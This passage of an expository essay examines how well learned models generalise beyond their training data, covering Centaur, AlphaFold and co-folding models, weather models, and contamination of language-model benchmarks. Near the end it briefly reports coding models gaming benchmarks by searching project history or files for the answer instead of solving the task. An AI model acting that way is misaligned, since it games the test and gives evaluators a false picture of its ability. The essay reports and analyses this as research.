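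Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur on experiments that were missing from its training data.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Choice among three options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | None |

The new story replaced spaceships with magic carpets but kept the same decision problem. Psych-101 had no experiments of this kind with exactly three options, but it had some with two and some with more. These tests went only a short way beyond the training data. The logical-reasoning test went further, because the team had deliberately left that subject out of the training data, but there was no suitable cognitive model for comparison. Centaur also did well in six other kinds of experiment, including moral decisions and economic games.

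Centaur's success with response times is closer to Whewell's idea. People tend to take longer when their choice is harder to predict, so Binz and colleagues used the uncertainty in each model's predicted choices to estimate response times. Estimates based on Centaur's predictions accounted for 87% of the variation, compared with 77% for the cognitive models. Centaur had learned from choices alone, so response times were a different kind of measurement from its training data, much like the one Busemeyer and Townsend had used.

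### Seven digits and 256 digits

A digit-span test measures short-term memory by asking a person to repeat a list of digits they have just heard or read. People can usually recall about seven. Centaur had beaten the cognitive models on a task of this kind (Bowers, 2025), so Bowers's team kept the task and changed the length of the list. In his comment on *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)*, Bowers reports that Centaur could often recall 256 digits correctly. He wrote "sometimes" in an earlier post, so the exact success rate is unclear, but no ordinary person could do it even occasionally.

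This test changes the experimental design. Within the original range of lengths, a model can learn which answers people tend to give without having anything like a human memory limit. A transformer can use every earlier digit in its context, so longer lists are not much harder for it. A model that reproduced the human limit would fail on long lists, as people do.

The team also tested a task in which people respond to a series of signals as fast as they can. When told to respond in one millisecond, Centaur gave accurate responses with that reaction time. This result is less telling than the one from asking for a longer list of digits, which is a much more ordinary change. The one-millisecond instruction is absurd, and the reaction time was only a number in the model's text.

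Bowers, Puebla and colleagues (2025) draw a broader conclusion from these tests in *Centaur: A model without a theory*. They praise Psych-101 as a resource but argue that Centaur lacks the most basic limits of human cognition, and that good predictions would not amount to an explanation even if it behaved correctly. The journal eLife objected that the criticism depended on a result that different training might change. Bowers accepts that another model might succeed but replies that the published one does not.

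### Predictions without the task

Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, removed information from Centaur's input to find out what its predictions depend on. They found that much of its advantage over cognitive models came from patterns in the order of people's choices. For example, someone who has pressed the same key several times may be likely to press it again, whatever the task. Centaur beat the cognitive models in some experiments even without a description of the task, but without the earlier choices it did worse than those models in others.

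Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, ran a similar check on the four tasks where Centaur had done best. They tried three changes:

- With the instructions removed but the record of events left in, Centaur beat the cognitive models on all four tasks.
- With an instruction to press J every time, it again beat them on all four.
- With only the participant's past key presses, it beat them on two of the four.

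Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues. The result with only key presses is good evidence that Centaur can use such cues, because it had no other information. The result with the instruction to press J is harder to interpret. Liu and Ding expected that a model that followed instructions would choose J every time, but the record showed a person pressing other keys too. A good predictor of that person's next choice might reasonably ignore the instruction.

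Centaur also predicted significantly better with the original text than in any of the altered conditions, so it made some use of the missing information. Patterns in people's choices are real features of behaviour, and using them for prediction is legitimate. The objection is that beating a cognitive model that ignores these patterns is weak evidence that Centaur has captured how people deal with the task itself.

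### The reply that Centaur is not a theory

Binz and colleagues describe turning Centaur into a unified theory of human cognition as the next step, which is consistent with the *Nature* editor's reply to Bowers. They also give an example of how a predictor could help with that step. In one experiment, people chose between two products after seeing four expert ratings of each. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, generated the explanation that people count the positive ratings and use the best expert's rating to break ties. Binz and colleagues turned this rule into a formula and examined the choices that Centaur predicted well but the formula did not. In those cases, people had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings because a better expert liked it.

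The team therefore replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two strategies. On a measure of fit where lower is better, the new formula scored 71.7, compared with 181.7 for the original rule and 72.5 for Centaur. Centaur's own mechanism didn't matter, because the team used the model only to find out which choices were predictable. The new formula is short enough for psychologists to read, and they can test it on new participants.

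The reply is a less convincing defence of Centaur as a simulator. According to the paper's abstract, the model can predict and simulate behaviour in "any experiment expressible in natural language". This claim of transfer is broad enough to include a digit-span test with a long list, so a failed prediction on that test would count against it even if Centaur is not presented as a theory.

Centaur's proposed uses also depend on transfer. In BBC Science Focus' *This ‘digital brain’ could soon simulate ethically forbidden experiments*, Binz suggests using Centaur to simulate experiments that psychologists can't currently run on real people, including unethical ones. Nobody could check those predictions directly against human data. For instance, a researcher who used Centaur to study how people cope with an overloaded memory might get results from a model whose memory never overloads.

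## Did models of proteins and weather pass tests of a different kind?

Predictions about proteins and weather are easier to check than Centaur's simulations of unethical experiments, because researchers can measure a protein's shape in a laboratory and can soon compare a forecast with the actual weather. Learned models in both fields have predicted very well. Researchers have also tested them in several other ways, with mixed results.

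### A competition with unpublished answers

Biologists can read a protein's sequence of amino acids for a few cents, but measuring its folded shape often takes months (Nielsen 2023, *How is AI impacting science?*). Scientists had been trying since the 1970s to calculate the shape from the sequence. Their progress was hard to judge because a team could present only the proteins on which its method happened to work.

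The Critical Assessment of protein Structure Prediction (CASP) has provided a fairer comparison every two years since 1994. Its organisers find proteins whose shapes laboratories have just measured or are about to measure, and give competitors only the sequences. According to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*, competitors typically have three weeks to respond, and the targets are harder on average than a randomly chosen new structure. The hardest category, free modelling, consists of proteins with no detectable relative of known structure. CASP avoids the problem of the reused test set because competitors can't tune their models to unpublished answers.

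Winners in the 2010s typically scored between 30 and 50 in free modelling, where the score is roughly the percentage of amino acids placed close to their true positions. In 2020, AlphaFold 2 scored 87. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports a median error of 0.96 ångströms for the protein's backbone across all categories, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. Jumper and colleagues also tested the network on 3,144 protein chains published after its training data ended, leaving out those with close relatives in the training set. The median error was 1.46 ångströms.

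These results are strong evidence that AlphaFold 2 predicts the shapes of newly measured proteins well. They are weaker evidence about how it does so, because the network's input includes the sequences of related proteins as well as the protein's own. If two amino acids are far apart in the chain but tend to change together from one species to another, they probably touch in the folded protein and have changed in ways that preserved its shape. A network could use many such clues to work out a structure without representing the forces that fold the chain. The clues are available for most natural proteins, so a blind test on natural proteins can't show how much the network depends on them.

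### Training without most known folds

In *OpenFold*, Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues (2024) rebuilt AlphaFold 2, including the training code that its developers had not released. This let them leave whole categories of protein out of training. They used a standard classification that sorts protein structures into 1,385 topologies, or overall arrangements of the chain. They set aside 100 for testing and trained new networks on all, half, a tenth or a twentieth of the rest.

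The network trained on 5% of the topologies learned from only about 2,000 chains. It reached an lDDT of nearly 0.6 on the topologies set aside for testing. lDDT measures, from 0 to 1, how well a prediction reproduces the distances between nearby parts of a protein. The first AlphaFold, which won CASP in 2018 after training on more than 100,000 chains, had a median lDDT of 0.62. The comparison is rough because the two networks were tested on different proteins.

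Ahdritz and colleagues also ran the networks on one common set of recent structures, which was not limited to unfamiliar topologies.

| Topologies available for training | Mean lDDT |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.806 |
| 50% | 0.786 |
| 10% | 0.678 |
| 5% | 0.567 |

All of these were short training runs, and a fully trained OpenFold scored about 0.90. Removing half the topologies from the training data made little difference, but removing 95% made the network much less accurate. Part of the loss came from having less variety rather than fewer examples, since a network trained on 6,400 chains from a tenth of the topologies did worse than one trained on 5,000 chains picked at random.

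In a harder version, the team trained one network mainly on proteins made of helices and another mainly on proteins made of sheets, in which stretches of the chain lie side by side. Both networks scored above 0.7 on proteins that contained helices and sheets, though each training set included small amounts of the other structure. When the helix-trained network predicted a protein made almost entirely of sheets, it failed to form them properly and put a small helix where none belonged.

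Ahdritz and colleagues suggest that the network learns mostly from local patterns, such as short fragments, rather than from whole folds. If so, the test proteins were more like the training data than the 95% figure implies, because the same fragments occur in many topologies. The materials tests had a similar weakness when near-copies of the removed crystals remained under another label. The networks also still received the related sequences, which earlier programs had used to predict structures without training on known structures. Ahdritz and colleagues therefore caution that nobody has shown that the design works on problems without this evolutionary information.

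Proteins that can take two shapes are a harder case because one sequence has two correct structures. *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* describes CFold, a version of AlphaFold 2 that Bryant and Noé retrained after removing the alternative shapes from its data. CFold correctly predicted 57% of the missing shapes, mostly those that differed modestly from the ones kept in the data. It consistently failed on fold-switching proteins, which rearrange their structure more drastically. The original AlphaFold 2 had predicted both shapes of some of these proteins, and CFold's failure supports the suspicion that AlphaFold 2 had memorized them. Schafer and Porter (2025) set out to test that suspicion in *AlphaFold2's training set powers its predictions of some fold‐switched conformations*.

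### Binding sites that should no longer bind

Many drugs work by fitting into a pocket on a protein. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, predicts a protein's shape together with the position of a small molecule attached to it, a task called co-folding. On a standard benchmark, it placed about 81% of molecules within 2 ångströms of their measured position, while the best earlier learned method placed 38%. When given the pocket's location, AlphaFold 3 reached 93% and a conventional physics-based program reached about 60%.

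Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, tested whether AlphaFold 3 and three similar models respond to the forces that hold such a molecule in place. They started with CDK2, a protein that binds the molecule ATP, and made three versions of it by replacing the 11 amino acids that touch ATP. In the first, they used glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removes most of the attraction between the protein and ATP. In the second, they used phenylalanine, which is bulky enough to fill the pocket where ATP binds. In the third, they replaced each amino acid with one of very different size and polarity.

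They also ran physics simulations to check what should happen. The table compares the simulated probability that ATP stays bound with the models' predictions.

| Binding site | Probability of binding in simulation | Predicted position of ATP |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.61 | In the site for all four models |
| Glycine | 0.42 | In the site for all four |
| Phenylalanine | 0.00 | Fully in the site for two, still drawn to it for the others |
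| Dissimilar amino acids | 0.00 | In the site for all four |

The glycine version is a weak test, because ATP can still bind there. The other two are much more severe, and in several of those predictions atoms overlapped in physically impossible ways. Memorization of CDK2 with ATP, which was in the training data, can't be the whole explanation, because three of the four models behaved the same way with a complex of MEK1 and a drug that was not.

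Masters and colleagues then tested AlphaFold 3 alone, applying the same three changes to 285 complexes. Under each change, more than half of the molecules it had originally placed correctly stayed where they were. These models always include the molecule in the structure they return, but they could move it elsewhere or report low confidence. Even among predictions with a confidence above 80 out of 100, between 42% and 52% kept the original position, compared with 78% when the site was intact. The team simulated only the individual case studies, so it is less certain how many of the 285 altered sites really lose their molecule.

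The models did respond to some changes. When the team attached methyl groups to glucose, which weakens its binding to a protein, AlphaFold 3 gradually moved it out of the pocket. Chai-1, another of the models, moved it out after the first methyl group, and Masters and colleagues consider this the expected response. But their simulation suggests otherwise, because glucose stayed bound 81% of the time with one methyl group and 6% of the time with two.

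The failures probably come from the models' inputs. Before predicting a structure, most of these models search databases for related proteins. When 11 amino acids in a long chain are changed, the search will usually still return the same relatives, all of which have a working pocket. The evolutionary information that helps with an unfamiliar fold therefore leads to the wrong prediction here.

### Unfamiliar complexes

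A drug designer might object that natural pockets are not filled with phenylalanine. Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) used real complexes instead in *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*. Their benchmark, Runs N' Poses, contains 2,600 complexes published after the training cutoff of the four models they compared. They measured how closely each complex resembled any training example, counting an example as similar only if it had a similar molecule in a similar position in a similar pocket.

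All four models, including AlphaFold 3, became steadily less accurate as the complexes became less familiar. They usually still predicted the protein well and found the right pocket, but they placed the molecule in it wrongly. Two comparisons help to explain why:

- A physics-based program that received the protein's true shape did about equally well on familiar and unfamiliar complexes. The unfamiliar ones are therefore not harder in themselves.
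- A crude method copied the molecule's position from the most similar training example. On the familiar complexes, it came quite close to AlphaFold 3.

Škrinjar and colleagues conclude that the models largely memorize how molecules sit in pockets. The high scores on the earlier benchmark are consistent with this, since 87% of its complexes closely resembled a training example. Boltz-2, a later model trained on almost two more years of published structures, was no better on complexes very different from its own training data.

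Isomorphic Labs (2026), the drug-discovery company that developed AlphaFold 3 with Google DeepMind, accepts that the model can perform poorly on unfamiliar complexes and has built a new system, IsoDDE, in response. On the least familiar group in Runs N' Poses, IsoDDE succeeded in 50% of cases and AlphaFold 3 in 23.3%. This improvement shows that the earlier models' failures on such cases were not due to a limit on learned models in general.

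The cause of the improvement is harder to identify because the company has not disclosed its method. In Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*, the computational biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi calls IsoDDE a major advance and suspects that its developers did something new. Diego del Alamo, of Takeda Pharmaceuticals, notes that Isomorphic had sought access to drug companies' private structures and that nobody outside knows how much such data contributed. Runs N' Poses measures familiarity against public structures, so a complex could count as unfamiliar even if the system had trained on a very similar private one. Gabriele Corso, who helped develop Boltz-2, doubts that private data were essential. The company's announcement also includes no test with disrupted binding sites, so IsoDDE might be as insensitive to such disruptions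 as the earlier models.

### Disturbing a learned atmosphere

Weather services traditionally make forecasts by solving equations for the motion of air, heat and moisture. A learned weather model receives the state of the atmosphere and predicts the state some hours later, then uses that prediction as its next input. Most of these models train on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. By 2023, several had matched or beaten the best conventional forecasts on standard scores.

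Hakim and Masanam (2024), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, wanted to know whether one of them, Huawei's Pangu-Weather, had learned how the atmosphere behaves or only which weather patterns tend to follow which. They gave it long-term average conditions, which don't resemble the weather on any actual day, and introduced disturbances whose effects meteorologists understand well:

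- Steady heating over the tropics produced the pattern of wind and pressure that theory predicts, with waves spreading towards higher latitudes.
- A local disturbance in the winter jet stream over the North Pacific grew into realistic storms with fronts.
- After a change to the pressure field alone, the winds came into balance with it within about six hours.
- A weak low-pressure area in the subtropical Atlantic grew into a hurricane if it was deep enough at the start, but not if they removed all moisture from the air.

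A model that only matched whole weather maps to similar ones in its training data would be unlikely to get all four right. Hakim and Masanam conclude that Pangu-Weather had encoded realistic physics. The results are good evidence for a limited claim about the model's mechanism, though the comparison with theory mostly relied on whether the patterns looked right. The moisture result is also less decisive than it seems, because a completely dry tropical atmosphere is such a strange input that it might have stopped a hurricane for other reasons.

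The same model did badly with much smaller disturbances. In a real atmosphere, tiny differences grow very fast at first. This is the butterfly effect, and it limits how far ahead anyone can forecast. Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, found that Pangu-Weather completely missed this rapid early growth, though it behaved much like a physics-based model when initial errors were as large as those in real forecasts. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that Pangu-Weather predicted the tracks of cyclones from 2020 to 2024 better than conventional models overall, but did worse on rare sudden turns, such as Typhoon Khanun's in 2023.

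### Training without the strongest storms

In *Can AI Weather Models Predict Out-of-Distribution Gray Swan Tropical Cyclones?* (2025), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested whether a model can predict a storm stronger than any it has seen. They trained separate versions of FourCastNet, a machine-learning weather model that two of them had helped to develop, on weather from 1979 to 2015. Hurricane categories run from 1 to 5 as wind speed increases. One version had all the data, and from the others they removed the periods with storms of Category 3 or above, either everywhere or only in the North Atlantic or the western Pacific. They tested every version on Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

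All the versions predicted global weather about equally well, but the one trained without strong storms could not predict the Category 5 storms accurately. According to Sun, its forecasts always showed a storm, but only one of Category 2. This is a clear case of underspecification, because the usual score did not reveal a difference that could determine whether a city evacuates. Cyclones cover so little of the globe that a model can get the strongest ones badly wrong with almost no effect on its global average.

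The versions whose training data lacked strong storms in only one ocean did better. They had some skill at predicting Category 5 storms there, apparently because they had learned from strong storms in other oceans. This surprised Sun and colleagues, because the region can be inferred from a model's inputs, so the model could have learned separate rules for each region. The result also helps to rule out the objection that removing data damaged the models in some general way, since the versions with a regional gap should then have struggled too.

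The same pattern appeared in a real storm in April 2024, when Dubai had about twice as much rain as the region's highest total in the training data. Google DeepMind's GraphCast predicted the storm eight days ahead. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to similar and stronger storms from other regions in the training data. It found no evidence that the model had extrapolated from weaker storms.

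### Record-breaking weather and the newer models

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compares several learned models, including GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, with the main high-resolution physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The comparison covers heat, cold and wind that broke the local records set in the learned models' training years. For these events, the learned models had larger errors than the physics-based model at nearly every forecast range. The learned models predicted too little heat for hot records and too little cold for cold ones, and the error grew with the margin by which the weather broke the record.

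We would expect this from a model that can't go far beyond its training data, but the training objective may also have contributed. Developers trained most of these models to minimize the average squared error. When the outcome is uncertain, the prediction with the lowest expected error is the average of the possible outcomes, which is milder than the extremes. A model can therefore underestimate records even when its training data include similar weather.

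Newer models avoid some of this blurring by producing an ensemble, a set of different forecasts that together represent the uncertainty. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) tested three of these models, Google DeepMind's GenCast and FGN and Nvidia's FourCastNet 3, on 178 cyclones of at least hurricane strength. For each storm, it checked whether a model's roughly 50 forecasts clustered more closely around the storm's true path than those of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble.

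| Model | Storms compared | Share on which it beat the physics ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| FourCastNet 3 | 106 from 2021–2023 | 58% |
| GenCast | 106 from 2021–2023 | 68% |
| GenCast, operational version | 41 from 2025 | 78% |
| FGN | 41 from 2025 | about 90% |

The comparison excludes storms that appeared in too few of the forecasts. This doesn't seem to have favored the learned models, since the 2025 storms appeared on average in 79% of FGN's forecasts, compared with 66% of the physics ensemble's. FGN also better predicted where the strongest winds would be.

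It was worse at predicting how strong cyclones would be. FGN and GenCast both underestimated peak winds in the first days of a forecast, while the physics ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference value. One reason may be that ERA5 makes cyclones too weak. The developers had continued training both models on more detailed data, but the storms they predicted were still similar in strength to those in ERA5.

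Chalumeau and colleagues also found that the models reproduced the physical link between stronger cyclones and lower central pressure, once the team had corrected for the models' weak winds. FGN's training did not directly reward reproducing this link, because its training score treats each variable and location separately. But the link is present throughout the training data, so FGN could reproduce it without deriving it from physical principles.

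These results change the earlier conclusion about storm tracks. They don't overturn the finding about storms stronger than any in the training data, because the team did not remove any storms from that data or evaluate such storms separately.

### Why one success did not predict another

The performance claim has the best support in both fields. CASP establishes it for AlphaFold 2 on the natural proteins that laboratories choose to measure, and the cyclone comparison establishes it for FGN's storm tracks. The OpenFold and FourCastNet experiments support transfer claims about designs rather than finished models, because the researchers retrained the networks each time. These experiments show that AlphaFold 2's design can handle unfamiliar folds, and that FourCastNet's can apply what it learns about storms in one ocean to another. IsoDDE's results support a transfer claim about unfamiliar complexes,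 subject to the doubt about its training data.

The mechanism claim got the least support from these tests. Hakim and Masanam's experiments support it for large-scale motions of the atmosphere, but the butterfly test counts against it for small ones. The tests with altered binding sites count strongly against the claim that AlphaFold 3 and similar models place molecules by tracking physical forces. They don't settle the philosophical dispute over whether AlphaFold contains a principle of folding, because folding a chain and binding a molecule are different problems.

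Some of the contrast comes from comparing different models, since AlphaFold 3 has a different design from AlphaFold 2 and relies less on related sequences. But the FourCastNet experiments varied only the training data, and one version succeeded where another failed. Success depended on whether the training data or the input still contained the information needed for the new case.

| New kind of case | Information still available | Result |
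|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar protein fold | Familiar fragments and related sequences | Partial success |
| Disrupted binding site | Related sequences, which point to the old site | Mostly failure |
| Strong cyclone in a new ocean | Strong cyclones in other oceans | Partial success |
| Cyclone stronger than any in training | Only weaker cyclones | Failure |

A model tested on an unfamiliar protein fold has seen no examples of the overall shape, but the evolutionary clues are still correct. Disrupting a binding site leaves those clues in place but makes them misleading. A model that depends on the clues should do well on the first test and badly on the second, whereas one that tracked the physical forces should do well on both. Weather tests differ in a similar way. Predicting a strong storm in a different ocean requires a model to apply a familiar pattern in a new place, but predicting a stronger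 storm than any in its training data requires it to extend the pattern. FourCastNet's success at the first task was no reason to expect success at the second.

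## Can language models be checked this way when their training data are unknown?

The researchers who tested FourCastNet on unfamiliar storms controlled its training data, so they could remove the strong storms from it. Nobody outside the company that develops a language model can usually do this. Developers train these models on much of the public internet and other material they seldom disclose, so outside researchers can't measure how much a test differs from the training data. A question that looks new may have been on a web page that the model processed many times.

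SWE-bench Verified is a coding benchmark made from real bugs in public software. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) calls it increasingly contaminated, meaning that test material has entered models' training data. In one of OpenAI's examples, quoted by Zheng, Lin and colleagues, Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a task's description and official fix when given only the task's identification code. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, cites a study in which models, given only the bug report, found the faulty file for up to 76% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, compared with up to 53% for other projects.

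*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) distinguishes such leaks from training aimed at a benchmark, in which a developer trains the model on similar questions or on the answer format, but not on the test questions themselves. A leak breaks the independence that the held-out guarantee requires, so the score no longer supports even a claim about performance. Training aimed at a benchmark doesn't undermine that claim, but it can turn an out-of-distribution test into a same-distribution one.

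A few developers publish their training data, which researchers can search directly. For other models, researchers use problems written after training ended, familiar problems with altered details, or unpublished tests.

### Problems written after training ended

A model can't have memorized the outcome of an event that happened after its training ended. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) compares models' accuracy on questions resolved before and after each model's cutoff, the date of its latest training data. Every model with enough earlier questions was more accurate on them, by 5 to 26 percentage points. The models' ranking also changed considerably when the researchers used only the 94 uncontaminated questions instead of all 208, with a rank correlation of 0.53 between the two rankings.

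*ORQA* (2026), a benchmark of professional knowledge, reports the opposite. Its fifteen models generally did as well or better on questions from sources published after their cutoffs, although GPT-5.4 had only three such questions. Both studies compare different questions before and after the cutoff, so a difference in difficulty could create a gap or hide one. *FIRE-Bench* (2026), which asks AI agents to rediscover published findings, sorted its tasks by difficulty and found no consistent advantage for the earlier ones. Developers have since released newer models, so the three studies' results are useful mainly as lessons about the method.

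The method is now harder to apply. According to *Beyond Passing Tests*, Anthropic gives June 2026 as the training cutoff for its current models, which leaves only a few months of usable problems. The review found no stated cutoff for models from DeepSeek, Qwen, Z.ai or Moonshot. A single cutoff date can also mislead, because later stages of training may use newer data. Nemotron 3 Ultra's main training data end in September 2025, but its later-stage data run to May 2026. One response is to keep adding questions, which LiveBench does every month according to *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026).

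New questions protect against leaks, but they may still amount to a same-distribution test. A new algebra question may differ from thousands of old ones only in its names and numbers. Similarly, the materials models' training data still contained near-copies of the crystals that had been removed.

### Familiar problems with altered details

If someone changes one number in a familiar problem, a model that recalls the answer will tend to give the old one, while a model that works it out should give a new one. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) pairs this edit with a paraphrase that leaves the correct answer unchanged, which helps show whether unfamiliar wording alone causes errors.

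MaxxBench, by Lo and Lo, applies the idea to software by changing the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark. In a replication published in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the altered ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. According to *DeepSWE Measuring frontier coding agents*, DeepSWE's creators wrote the original tasks from scratch so that no model would have seen the solutions in its main training data.

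The drops may mean that developers had since trained their models on these or similar tasks, but the altered tasks may also be harder. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) re-examined altered school mathematics problems and found several causes of failure in small, older models. Some models had trouble with arithmetic on larger numbers, while others did seem to repeat patterns from their training data.

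A model's output can be stronger evidence than a drop in its score. One task in Terminal-Bench 4.0, another coding benchmark, asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach. A hidden grading program checks that each voice stays within a certain range, but the instructions don't mention ranges. When researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it included all four ranges. Textbooks on harmony give typical ranges, so this example alone proves little. But an automatic judge also found apparent hidden rules in the model's normal work on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor, Kimi K3. In the study that this work replicated, Schaeffer and Räuker edited a task to contradict a hidden rule, and the model they tested kept following the rule, which neither a harder task nor a lucky guess would explain.

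In *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026), changing names or numbers in school mathematics problems lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's score by only 1.3 percentage points. The large drops on coding tasks are a more relevant warning for current models.

### Private tests

Researchers can also keep their questions secret. For *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026), Specific Labs licensed private code from businesses and tested eight combinations of model and coding tool on ten tasks. The best combination, which used Claude Fable 5.1, succeeded in 38.8% of its attempts.

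The 640 runs consist of eight attempts by each combination at each of the ten tasks. Repeating a task reduces the effect of luck on that task but provides no information about other tasks. Even if the ten tasks were a random sample of company work, Hoeffding's inequality would give a 95% margin of √(3.69/20), or about 43 percentage points. This bound is cautious, but ten tasks can't provide a precise estimate for other companies' code.

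Test questions are also hard to keep secret, because anyone who tests a model on a company's servers has to send the questions there. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) used a dataset that its creator had kept off the public web until publication, and warns that an unseen benchmark may be partly contaminated a few months later.

Answers can leak during the test as well. Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successful solutions on SWE-bench Pro retrieved the fix instead of deriving it. OpenAI had recommended that benchmark as the replacement for SWE-bench Verified. Opus 4.8 is no longer current, but the behaviour persists. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave frontier models unseen problems in an environment where the answer could not leak. Nearly every model still searched the project's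 history or the computer's files for the answer, mostly on the hardest problems.

A private test that uses recent tasks and blocks access to the answers would rule out most forms of recall. It would still be a coding test, so success would support the claim that the model's performance transfers to coding for other companies, but would provide little evidence about other kinds of work.

### One ability or several causes?

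Some people infer that a model has a general ability from its success on many unrelated benchmarks. The argument resembles consilience, since it would be a strange coincidence if a model had separate shortcuts for law, chemistry and coding. Psychologists have argued similarly about people since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others, and attributed this to a common factor.

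In the simplest version, model i's score on benchmark j, measured in standard deviations from the average, is

xᵢⱼ = λⱼgᵢ + eᵢⱼ

where gᵢ is the model's level of the common factor, λⱼ is how strongly the benchmark reflects that factor, and eᵢⱼ covers everything specific to that model and benchmark. If the specific parts are unrelated to one another and to the factor, the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their λ values. For values of 0.9 and 0.8, it is 0.72.

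The calculation can show that correlated scores share a factor, but not what the factor is. Suppose every model can work out 60% of the answers on any benchmark, and the models differ only in how much they have memorized. A model that has memorized a share s of every benchmark will score 60 + 40s per cent on each, so models with s equal to 0, 0.25 and 0.5 will score 60%, 70% and 80%. The scores correlate perfectly across benchmarks, and the common factor is exposure to the tests.

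Leaks can affect many subjects at once. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a model from Baidu, had the highest average of four models on 20 benchmarks. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, the model received a few solved examples and a test question, then kept writing. It reproduced other test questions and their answers, including a typing error from one benchmark. These questions covered code, science, mathematics and general knowledge. Counting every reproduced question as wrong lowered the model's average from 85.2 to 68.6 and moved it from first place to last.

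That adjustment is too harsh to measure ability, because it also takes away credit for questions the model could have solved unaided. A fairer comparison uses only the questions the model did not reproduce, and the published figures are enough to calculate its accuracy on them.

| Benchmark | Questions reproduced | Accuracy on all questions | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (code) | 96.3% | 100% | 100% |
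| OpenBookQA (science) | 85.4% | 98.6% | about 97% |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 80.1% | 91.2% | about 86% |

The model did almost as well on the remaining questions, although HumanEval had only six of them. The leak's effect on the scores is unclear because the model may have been able to solve most of the leaked questions anyway, or it may have memorized some of the remaining ones without reproducing them word for word.

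A shared format can also make scores rise together. Many coding benchmarks grade solutions with tests taken from the original software project. Ding (2026), in *What the Specification Did Not Say*, found that in 25 of 98 tasks on one benchmark, the tests required a name or file path that the task didn't state and a model couldn't infer. This favours models that reproduce the original project's names. Removing the affected tests didn't substantially change the ranking, so the flaw explains little of the ranking.

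Training aimed at benchmarks would produce a common factor only if developers targeted many benchmarks, or if gains on one spread to others. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (2026) cites a study that found limited transfer from one coding benchmark to other tests. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reports that six models that scored between 47% and 55% on an earlier version of its benchmark scored between 24% and 46% on the new one. The scores may be more spread out because some models were tuned to tasks like the old ones. They could also reflect differences in ability, since the new tasks are larger and graded more strictly.

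*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) compares benchmarks to look for scores that became inflated after a benchmark's release. This can reveal tuning to one benchmark, but it could miss a leak that raised scores on both benchmarks.

Even when a model's success in many subjects is genuine, it may not come from a single ability. Freeborn (2026) argues in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* that neural networks often rely on many locally reliable fragments instead of a few general principles. Freeborn leaves language models for separate treatment, but the same could be true of them. A larger model trained on more text could improve at law and chemistry for different reasons, and its scores would still rise together. Broad success is therefore better evidence that a model will do well on similar new benchmarks than that it has one general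 ability.

### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, people can sometimes verify an answer without relying on past success. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs, and its checker confirms that every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof was found with the company's model Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, after several independent checks.

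To accept the theorem, people need to know that the Lean statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, that the proof relies on no unaccepted axioms, and that the checker is sound. They can check all of this without knowing how Claude works. Scorzato's demand that people understand a model's assumptions doesn't apply here, because someone has checked the output independently.

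The proof is also unusually good evidence of the model's ability, because there was no known solution to memorize. But a published success doesn't show how many attempts failed, and according to Alpöge, a person guided the approach until near the end. Checking this proof also doesn't justify believing the model's next answer if nobody checks it.

### A correct result with a wrong explanation

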